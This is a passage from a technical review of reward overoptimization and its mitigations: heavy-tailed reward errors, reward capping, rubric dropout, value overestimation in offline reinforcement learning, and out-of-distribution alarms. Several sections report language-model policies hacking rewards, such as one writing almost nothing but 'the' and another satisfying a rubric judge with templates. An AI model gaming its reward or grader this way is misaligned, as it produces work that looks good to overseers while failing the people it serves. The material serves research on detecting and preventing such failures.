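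They tested the penalty by raising a proxy's scores to a power, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. With a power of 8, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They used the same β throughout, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for orders above 1, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty being stricter rather than from its different shape.

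### Independence, finite inputs and training dynamics

The theorems about the failure of a KL penalty need no assumption of independence. The theorem about failure when selecting responses by their score does need it, and so do the reassuring theorems. Kwa and colleagues show with an example that unbiased errors are not enough. Suppose utility is normal with standard deviation 1. The reward model has no error on responses with utility below −1 or above 1, and a normal error with standard deviation 2 on the rest. For any given utility, the error averages zero. Yet nearly all the responses with very high scores come from the middle group, because only there can an error lift the score. As the threshold rises, their average utility approaches 1 and stops there. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the middle responses those near 1 need the smallest error.)

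This kind of dependence can explain why overoptimization occurs even when scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. They also mention other explanations, for example that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

A second objection is that a language model with a limited context accepts finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum, and no bounded distribution is strictly heavy-tailed. This weakens the theorem only if the maximum is low. If no response scores much above 100, a policy has to score near 100 about a tenth of the time to raise its average score by 10 points, and raising that chance from 1 in 10,000 requires about 0.6 nats of KL divergence. If the maximum is in the millions, the policy can get the same gain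 by scoring a million once in 100,000 responses, so the table still applies.

Training may also fail to find the policies the theorem describes. Reinforcement learning only reinforces responses that the policy generates, and a response with a probability of 1 in a trillion has about a 1 in a million chance of appearing in a million samples. Kwa and colleagues therefore say the result depends on how training proceeds. They expect the reward and the divergence to grow together more often, which might still allow utility to rise.

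The danger is greater when training can reach the extreme responses in small steps. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error, which depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers added the error deliberately, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can exploit a heavy tail, but not that real reward models have one.

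### Capping each reward

A developer who can't be sure of the tail can remove it by capping the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward, which compares the policy's response with a reference response from the starting model:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the policy's response and the reference response. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the probability that a person prefers the policy's response. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and never more than 1, so even a response that scores a million points above the reference earns at most 0.5 more than the reference. Making such a response occur 1 time in 100,000 would add no more than 0.000005 to the average reward, so the policy in the table would gain almost nothing.

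Fu and colleagues compared this with other ways of transforming the score. They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and are corrected for answer length. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. In the formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and r₈₅ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores.

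| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% |
| Standardised | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% |
| Clipped | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | −ln(1 + e^(−(r − r₈₅))) | 47.6% |
| Min–max | r rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))) | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it may have failed because its limits depend on the scores of recent responses and can rise as the policy learns to score higher. Fu and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the formula suggests this reason. If the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling is 3 when the average score is 2, and 9 when the average is 8. The policy can therefore keep earning more by shifting the whole distribution of scores upwards, because clipping only affects scores that are far from the recent average.

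Min–max scaling also uses running statistics, so a moving limit cannot be the whole explanation. But its reward always stays between 0 and 1, and each extra point adds less to it as the range of scores widens. If scores have ranged from 0 to 10, one more point adds 0.1 to the reward, while under clipping it adds a full point anywhere between the limits. The KL penalty therefore offsets more of the gain from a higher score. This protection was partly temporary, since the win rate under min–max scaling declined when Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training. Under Preference as Reward, it stayed high.

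A separate test by Fu and colleagues supports using fixed limits. They counted any score above a ceiling, such as 5, as equal to the ceiling. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, and a stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

The sigmoid doesn't stop the policy from entering the region where the reward model is unreliable. The predicted preference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference, and was unreliable beyond that. At 0.8 the sigmoid still rises at nearly two thirds of its initial rate, so increasing the lead still raises the policy's reward substantially.

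Results on other models were mixed. PPO training collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B without shaping but stayed stable with Preference as Reward. With GRPO, an algorithm that has no separate value estimate, Llama's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent without shaping and ended near 62 per cent with it. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO did slightly better without shaping (84 per cent) than with it (81 per cent). Fu and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from steadier value estimates, and that the method mainly makes good performance last longer and does little to raise its peak.

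### Capping the average reward

A cap must apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a sigmoid to the average reward and subtracts the KL divergence. Suppose the base policy's average reward is 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.5. The power-law policy from the table raises the average to 20, where the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. No policy can raise the sigmoid much higher, so the only remaining improvement is to reduce the divergence. The best policies under this objective are therefore nearly identical to the base policy apart from a few responses with enormous scores, and their utility is no better.

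Limiting the divergence instead of the reward leaves a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error and how extreme those errors are. When the divergence is limited and the average reward is already huge, the policy loses very little reward by making its ordinary responses worse, and it can then use more of the allowed divergence for more extreme errors.

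### A bounded reward can still mislead

A cap limits the size of each error, but a policy can also collect small errors on every response. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward cannot exceed 1, so it cannot be heavy-tailed.

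In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. The stronger judge's score, used as the gold reward, peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. By step 600, the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold reward fell by about 22 points from its peak.

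The policy had learned to satisfy the training judge with templates. Many rubrics contain general criteria, such as being well organised, that a fixed set of headings can meet whatever the answer says. Late in training, the science answers all ran up to the length limit. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the training judge wrongly accepted about 40 per cent of the medical criteria, as measured by the stronger judge. No single mistake by the training judge could add more than the weight of one criterion to the reward, but the policy could exploit the same mistakes on every prompt.

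The stronger judge can also be wrong. A bias that grows as the policy changes could make its curve fall while the other rises, though a constant bias could not, because it would only shift the curve up or down. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers, and the spread of templates supports their interpretation.

Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average gold reward over steps 400 to 600 by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions. The gold reward still declined from its peak, but by less. On science, it fell 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Since the reward was bounded in both cases, the improvement came from making the errors harder to exploit, not from limiting their size.

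### The price of a cap

A cap removes the difference in reward between a large outcome and a much larger one. Under Preference as Reward, a response that scores 10 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.99995, and one that scores 20 points above gets practically 1. For a learned score this loss is often acceptable, because comparison data provide little information about such large differences.

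Capping rewards does harm when the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Profits and losses in finance are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards has no incentive to consider the very large ones. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1, which usually does little damage in a game. Suppose the same limits apply to an action with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Its average reward is −9.01 before capping and 0.98 after, so the agent will learn to take it. The result would be the same if the rare loss were a billion, or an irreversible outcome with no agreed value.

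One compromise is to cap only the gains. Training pushes a policy toward high scores, so it favours responses whose value the reward model greatly exaggerates and steers the policy away from those whose harm the model exaggerates. The log-sigmoid in Fu and colleagues' comparison caps rewards in this way. It never exceeds 0, but it falls almost linearly for very poor responses, so a response 1,000 points below the reference level still counts as much worse than one 10 points below. Its win rate of 47.6 per cent was far better than that of the unshaped reward but slightly worse than with no training. It also used a higher reference level than Preference as Reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving losses uncapped. When losses are uncapped, a single exaggerated harm can also teach the policy to avoid something useful.

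## Value estimates that exceed every return in the data

A reward model scores a finished response. Many systems instead act repeatedly, and an early action may matter mainly because of what it makes possible later. Their developers train a value estimate, written Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward if the system takes action a in state s and then acts well. An episode's return is the total reward the system actually collects in it. A value estimate can be higher than every return in the data and still be correct.

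### Training on the network's own predictions

A network could learn values by waiting for each episode to end. Q-learning instead moves Q(s, a) after every step towards a target, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, write as

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The second term is the network's own prediction for the next action with the highest estimated value.

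Q-learning can combine parts of different episodes. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) uses a task with two steps, where action A earns 0 and action B earns 1 at each step. Suppose the data contain only the episodes "B then A" and "A then B", each with a return of 1. Without discounting, Q-learning gives B a value of 1 at the second step and 1 + 1 = 2 at the first. No recorded episode had a return of 2, but the estimate is correct because the data contain both steps it relies on.

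### How one overestimate spreads and grows

The same calculation goes wrong when the action with the highest estimated value is missing from the data. Suppose the recorded action in some state has a true value of 1, and the network wrongly gives an unrecorded action there a value of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards along the way, the target one step earlier is 7.2 instead of 0.9, and two steps earlier it is 6.5 instead of 0.81. The mistake about an unrecorded action therefore makes the network's estimates for recorded actions wrong too.

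A single error copied backward in this way shrinks by a tenth at each step, but taking the maximum keeps adding new errors. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.5 on average. When every state adds an error of this size, the accumulated overestimate approaches 13.9.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe a faster kind of growth, which they call self-excitation, in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. For example, a very simple network might compute an action's value as w times the action's size. The data contain only actions of size 1, but the system could also take an action of size 2. No action earns a reward, so every true value is 0.

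If w starts at 1, the unrecorded action has an estimated value of 2, and the target for the recorded action is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Fitting this target raises w to 1.8. The unrecorded action's estimated value then rises to 3.6, and the next target is 3.24. After four rounds, the estimate for the recorded action is 10.5. The estimate keeps growing because each increase in it raises the target by 1.8 times as much.

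Ordinary ReLU networks are prone to estimating values above every return in the data because their outputs continue in straight lines beyond the data. Yue and colleagues found that the actions with the highest estimated values moved to the edge of the allowed range. In one run, they used the estimates from steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at about step 605, and training collapsed at about that step. Their analysis leaves out the slowly updated second network that many practical systems use to compute targets.

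A system that can still act may correct such errors by trying the overrated action and observing the result. Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens without this correction. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

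Value estimates may be far too high even when the training loss is low. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without discounting and with a known final value, the error at any step equals the sum of the one-step errors from there onward. If each of 100 one-step errors is 0.1 too high, the first estimate is 10 too high, but the average squared loss is only 0.01. If the one-step errors are instead independent and vary in sign, the total is typically about 1. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that larger networks did little or nothing to reduce this accumulation in its tests.

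### A ceiling on true values

Some overestimates are certainly wrong. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no true value can exceed

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) gives the general ceiling as the maximum reward divided by (1 − γ). The estimate of 10.5 in the example above is above this ceiling, so it must be an error, whatever the data contain.

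An estimate of 9 is possible but may have no support in the data. If every recorded episode earned about 0.3 per step, the discounted returns were about 3, and a value of 9 would require an average of 0.9 per step. The system may have found a better combination of recorded steps, or it may have overrated an action it has never seen. The estimate is below the ceiling in either case, so comparing it with the ceiling can't show which happened.

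The ceiling on value estimates, the maximum reward divided by one minus the discount factor, is often too high to catch errors. In a maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, no true value exceeds 1. The formula still allows values up to 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 100 with 0.99. It also requires the largest reward the task's rules allow, which may be higher than the largest in the data.

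### Remedies and their assumptions

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, restricts a policy to actions like those in the data. It trains a second model to generate such actions, samples several of them, allows small adjustments, and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. In its simplest version, the resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the one that collected the data if the task is finite and has no randomness, and the data contain complete episodes. When outcomes are random, exact evaluation may need infinitely many examples. The restriction also relies on the data containing good actions, or actions close to them.

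**Penalising unseen actions.** Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss:

α · (average Q of actions the policy favours − average Q of recorded actions)

This pushes down the values of actions that the policy tends to choose but that are missing from the data. With a large enough α, the average value estimate for the policy stays below its true value. The basic proof assumes that every action had some chance of appearing in the data, and the results for neural networks cover only some cases.

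Kumar and colleagues used three datasets from the hopping robot to measure how far predicted values were above or below the policy's true discounted return. The ensemble methods use the lowest prediction from several networks, a common protection against overestimation. BEAR keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

| Method | Medium data | Medium and expert data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
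| Ensemble of 2 | +26 trillion | +3.7 million | +15 million |
| Ensemble of 20 | +885,000 | +24,050 | +2,470 |
| BEAR | +4.3 | +65.9 | +1,399 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.5 | −43.2 | −10.9 |

Even using 20 networks did not prevent huge overestimates, so the networks must have shared much of the error. Conservative Q-learning was the only method in the table that never overestimated. But *RankQ* (2026) points out that this method's penalty has no limit, so long training can push the values of unseen actions far too low.

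Layer normalisation bounds a network's output and weakens the link between its value estimates for recorded actions and those for distant ones, which interrupts self-excitation. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the recorded steps from nine robot datasets, adding layer normalisation raised conservative Q-learning's total score from about 50 to 300. It made little difference when they used all the data.

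Bounded values can still favour the wrong action. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that recorded actions in four datasets averaged 62 to 84 per cent of the maximum size, while the actions the network rated best averaged 94 to 99 per cent, even with layer normalisation. The paper's remedy scales up rewards and trains the network to give low values to impossible actions, often hundreds of times outside the allowed range. Values then tend to decrease for actions beyond the data. The remedy cautiously assumes that unseen actions near the edge of the allowed range are worse than the best recorded ones, which the data cannot confirm.

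*B3C* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) clips the predicted value in each target at the best return in the data. A categorical value head has a similar limit built into its output. Policies trained with B3C still had a higher average return than the best recorded episode on 7 of 12 datasets from fully observable robot tasks. In the medium dataset for a running robot controlled by six agents, the best episode had a return of 2,114, while the learned policy averaged 4,757.

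The result is consistent with the cap because the cap uses undiscounted returns, while the value estimates are discounted. If a policy earns 4,757 evenly over 1,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted value is only about 476. A cap of 2,114 is above that value but still stops estimates from growing into the millions. The policy also only needs the actions' values to be in the correct order. Clipping did not cause most of the improvement in this case, since the same method without clipping averaged 4,668.

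**Gumbel regression.** Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, avoid the maximum over unseen actions by estimating a soft maximum over recorded ones. For values x and an estimate h, they minimise the average of

e^((x − h)/β) − (x − h)/β − 1

The best h is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(x/β). If three equally common recorded actions have values of 1, 2 and 3, this gives about 2.3 for β = 1 and 2.9 for β = 0.1. A very large β gives the average, 2. The result never exceeds the largest value in the sample. Unlike the threshold methods, then, this method does not extrapolate a tail, despite its name.

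Garg and colleagues apply extreme value theory to the errors in value estimates, arguing that repeatedly taking the maximum of independent errors with exponential tails leads to a Gumbel distribution. Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) object in *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* that one network produces all the estimates, so the errors are not independent. The exponential in the loss also makes training unstable. With β = 1, a value 10 above the estimate adds about 22,000 to the loss, and with β = 0.5 it adds about 485 million. Omura and colleagues replace the exponential with the first few terms of its power series, which made training more stable but moved the estimate closer to the ordinary average.

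### Overestimation in 2025 and 2026

The problem persists in recent work. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of improving an action by following the slope of the value estimate. The method that found the actions with the highest estimated values also moved farthest from the data, and its actions did not perform well.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues reduce how often the network relies on its own predictions. Their method follows the recorded rewards for another step only if the network's value estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several actions sampled from a model of the data. Otherwise it uses the usual one-step target. The method beat both one-step and fixed-length targets on long simulated tasks, although most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps.

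Other researchers try to be less cautious about unseen actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) separates unseen actions into helpful and harmful ones and discourages only the harmful ones. The actions it labels helpful have higher estimated values, but that is weak evidence that they are better, since overrated actions would also have higher estimates. The returns a policy earns when it runs are a better test.

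### Asking for more than the best example

A Decision Transformer does not estimate values. It learns to predict the next recorded action from recent states, recent actions and the return still to come. At test time, the user supplies a desired return, and the model produces actions to match. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as close to imitation. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally request a return higher than the theoretical maximum to encourage the model to choose its best behaviour.

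*Decision Transformer* (2021) reports the original tests, in which requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated. It also reports that in some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could take requests above the best return in the data, and concludes that the model can sometimes extrapolate. However, the model exceeds its data only if the return it achieves, not just the one requested, is higher than the best recorded return.

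The two-step task shows why this can fail. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 2 has seen only returns of 1 from the first state, half starting with A and half with B. According to the analysis in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, it follows those examples and chooses the worse first action half the time. Q-learning chooses correctly after training on the same two episodes because it estimates the value of each step separately.

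A model asked for a high return can also choose an action that earned it only by luck, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble and earn 1 on average. If the model is asked for 20, no training example matches the request, and nothing in training determines the response.

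*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) distinguishes between combining recorded steps in a new order and choosing actions absent from the data. It found that Decision Transformers had limited ability to choose such actions. Adjusting their actions to raise a value estimate let them do so, but this brings back the risk that the estimate is wrong for those new actions.

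### Designs optimised against a learned score

Engineers face a one-step version of the problem when they have a database of measured designs, such as molecules or robot bodies, and want a better design. They can train a model to predict a design's score, then repeatedly adjust the design to raise the prediction, a procedure called gradient ascent.

Suppose a design has one setting, x, and its true score is 10x − x². The data cover settings from 0 to 4, so the best recorded score is 24. If the model continues in a straight line from the edge of the data, it predicts 24 + 2(x − 4).

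| Setting | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 26 | 25 |
| 7 | 30 | 21 |
| 10 | 36 | 0 |

Searching slightly beyond the data finds a design better than any recorded. Searching further leads to the same overoptimization seen with reward models, and the design with the highest prediction is the worst in the table.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) applies the idea of conservative Q-learning here. During training, the method runs gradient ascent on the model to generate designs, then lowers predictions that are too high for those designs. It aims to prevent overestimates near the data but does not guarantee this for distant designs. Too strong a penalty would also hide the real improvement at x = 5.

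Gradient ascent sometimes works without this protection. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of benchmark tasks for such methods, found that simple approaches, including plain gradient ascent, did comparatively well. It also concluded that methods in this area need careful tuning. In the example, that means stopping at x = 5, although the predictions give no reason to stop there. *Design-Bench* leaves for future work the question of how to choose models and settings without new measurements.

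## Detecting that a case may fall outside the training range

A predicted value does not show whether the case resembles the training data, so developers add separate alarms that score each case and sound when the score passes a threshold. Developers usually have many familiar cases and few unfamiliar ones, so they often choose the threshold by the rate of false alarms they can accept. For example, they may set it at the level that 5 per cent of familiar cases exceed. If 1 case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, even an alarm that catches every unfamiliar case will then sound for about 50 familiar cases for each unfamiliar one.

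Two measures describe an alarm's accuracy. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar cases the alarm lets through when it is set to let through 95 per cent of familiar ones, so a random alarm has a miss rate of 95 per cent. The ranking accuracy, usually called AUROC, is the chance that the alarm scores a random unfamiliar case higher than a random familiar one, which is 50 per cent for a random alarm.

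### Distance and density in feature space

A common alarm measures how far a network's features for an input x lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each class c and keeps the smallest result:

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 5 in the first feature then adds 25 to D, while the same difference in the second adds only 0.25.

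The distance can only reflect features the network learned in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's feature space, and the distance-based detector had a ranking accuracy of 54 per cent.

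Larger networks learn more features, but the features of familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap somewhat. To measure this overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image, which a real detector could not do because it would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's ranking accuracy on the hardest dataset was below 95 per cent. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier or features from earlier layers might reduce it.

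The distance also counts many features that are irrelevant to the unfamiliar cases. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised ranking accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one unfamiliar dataset made others harder to detect, so to choose them a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar data the model would encounter.

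Another method fits a probability density to the familiar data and flags inputs with low density. Li and colleagues show with a simple example that a more accurate density can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar values are normal with mean 0, unfamiliar values are normal with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The true density of the familiar data is the same at −2 and 2, so both look equally suspicious, and a random unfamiliar value ranks as more suspicious than a random familiar one 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong density centred far to the left raises this to 92 per cent by treating every larger value as more suspicious, which helps only because the unfamiliar values happen to lie to the right.

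### Confidence scores and trained detectors

A simpler method is to flag inputs for which a classifier has low confidence, meaning that it gives a low probability to its top class. Across 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that detection methods based on the classifier's output had an average miss rate above 60 per cent. Classifiers often have low confidence on familiar photographs that contain several objects, and they can be as confident on some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures, as on familiar ones.

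Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong answers. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that feature-based detectors were better than the network's confidence scores at spotting unusual medical images but worse at spotting images the network got wrong. A hospital that switched from confidence scores to a feature-based detector could therefore miss more wrong diagnoses.

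Developers can instead train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such examples and compared the resulting detectors with four standard detection methods. The familiar texts were online comments or exchanges about unethical behaviour. The table gives miss rates.

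| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Best standard alarm | Trained on generated examples | Trained on real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments | Another toxicity dataset | 84% | 13% | 5% |
| Unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 24% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Unethical behaviour | Other harms, first set | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| Unethical behaviour | Other harms, second set | 92% | 66% | 51% |

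The trained detectors recognised maths problems as unfamiliar almost perfectly but missed many texts on subjects close to the familiar ones. A detector also needs training examples that resemble the unfamiliar cases it has to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in that class, but often not hamsters and mice.

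### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the standard deviation of their predictions can help flag a case that may fall outside the training range. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part, b, and an individual part. The standard deviation measures only the individual parts. If b is 10 and the individual parts have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions are close together but wrong by about 10.

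The trees in a random forest can make nearly the same wrong prediction outside the training range. For the forest fitted to y = 2x on inputs up to 10, the trees' predictions at x = 15 average 19.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the true value is 30. At x = 1,000 the predictions agree just as closely, and the true value is 2,000. Networks can share errors too, as when value estimates from an ensemble of 20 networks were far too high.

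For reward models, Bukharin and colleagues call disagreement high when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average on responses from the starting model. If disagreement on those responses were normally distributed, about 2.5 per cent of them would exceed this threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues tested disagreement as a warning signal, using two reward models trained on the same comparisons in different random orders. On ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On responses from a policy trained to attack one of the models, the correlation was −0.70, so responses with higher disagreement tended to be worse. But that policy had searched for responses that one model scored high and the other scored low, and the correlation may be weaker for responses that arise in normal training. Disagreement also misses responses that both models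 overrate, such as long ones if both have learned to prefer length. Earlier studies that Bukharin and colleagues review found that ensembles slow the exploitation of reward errors but do not prevent it.

More training data can make disagreement between models less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a classifier's last layer and found that it shrank with more familiar examples, until detection was about as poor as with a single model. The added data reduced uncertainty about how to separate the known classes, which is little help in judging whether an input belongs to any of them. Because the experiment varied only the last layer, it doesn't show how quickly disagreement would shrink among whole networks with different starting weights.

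### Thresholds from a fitted tail

If false alarms must be rare, the threshold may have to be higher than all the scores recorded for familiar cases. Suppose a system handles a million cases a day and its operators can check ten false alarms a day. They need a threshold that 1 familiar case in 100,000 exceeds, but they have scores for only 10,000 familiar cases. They can estimate the threshold by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores and extrapolating. This method comes from extreme value theory, and Engelke and colleagues list anomaly detection among the theory's uses.

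In the earlier worked example, where 5 per cent of scores exceed 100 and the scale σ is 20, the threshold should be 182 if γ is −0.2, 270 if it is 0 and 549 if it is 0.2. If the operators assume that γ is 0 when it is really 0.2, they will set the threshold at 270 and get about 350 false alarms a day instead of ten.

The fitted tail controls only the rate of false alarms. It contains no information about unfamiliar cases, and a dangerous case that scores 150 will fall below all three thresholds and not be flagged. Any unnoticed anomalies among the "familiar" scores also make the fitted tail heavier, which raises the threshold.

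### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction puts limits on the outcome itself. For an upper limit at confidence 1 − α, the usual version has four steps:

1. Fit a model Q(x) that predicts a high quantile of the outcome.
2. Calculate the score s = y − Q(x) for each of n calibration cases that were not used for fitting.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
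4. Predict that a new outcome will be at most Q(x) + q.

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking, and the same symmetry determines the chance of a new record. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the limits may then be too wide to be useful.

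With 999 calibration cases, the new score has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest. The largest calibration score therefore gives a limit at 99.9 per cent confidence. For 99.95 per cent confidence, step 3 requires a 1,000th calibration score, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinite limit.

The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With a single set of 999 cases, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that a 99.9 per cent limit will fail on more than 0.2 per cent of new cases, twice the stated rate. The guarantee is an average over inputs as well. If 1 per cent of cases are of an unusual kind, a 99 per cent limit can fail on every one of them and still meet the guarantee. A finite limit for an unfamiliar input is therefore no evidence that the model predicts reliably for that input.

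### Extreme conformal prediction

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gets finite limits at higher confidence by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the calibration scores above their 95th percentile. A simple estimate of the required quantile was often too low, so the paper uses the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a 99.99 per cent limit, this is the upper end of a 99.995 per cent confidence interval for the 99.995th percentile of the scores. The two error allowances of 0.005 per cent add up to the permitted 0.01 per cent.

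The new guarantee holds only if that confidence interval is correct, which requires the generalized Pareto formula to fit above the chosen threshold. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the method has no guarantee for finite samples. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can provide one beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

The tests covered confidence levels from 99.9 to 99.999 per cent on simulated outcomes with power-law tails, using 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases. When the starting predictions were the true quantiles, the recommended version reached the target average coverage in every setting. With a neural network's predictions, it fell slightly short in one setting, at 99.999 per cent with 10,000 cases. The evidence is limited at 99.999 per cent with 1,000 cases, where only 50 scores lie above the threshold and the calculation had numerical problems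 in 85 per cent of repetitions. At less extreme levels, the limits were often higher than necessary, especially for outcomes with normal tails.

Pasche and colleagues also applied the method to the river Aare at Bern. They calibrated five models on ten years of daily flows from 1951 and tested them on the following 38 years. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same season as the day being predicted. Ordinary conformal limits were infinite at the two highest confidence levels. The extreme conformal limits were finite and met the target for every model. On 25 July 1973, for example, the river exceeded the neural network's own 99.99 per cent prediction but stayed below the corrected limit.

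At 99.99 per cent, a correct limit should fail on an average of 1.4 test days, so meeting the target means failing at most once. A limit that failed twice as often as it should would have about a 23 per cent chance of passing this test. Pasche and colleagues also left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed, so the test does not measure how well the limits would perform after such a change, when the calibration data no longer represent the river.

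### Abstaining by default

A developer can also choose the rewards so that a network with no useful information picks a safe action. Kang and colleagues did this with the reward-predicting network described earlier. The reward was 1 for naming an image's class correctly, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally likely classes, an uninformed guess has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to its constant output abstains.

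Kang and colleagues compared this network with a standard classifier on four image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often while the classifier almost never did, so the gap in reward grew. The reward-predicting network came much closer than the classifier to the reward of a third system, which abstained whenever its confidence fell below the best possible threshold, calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves.

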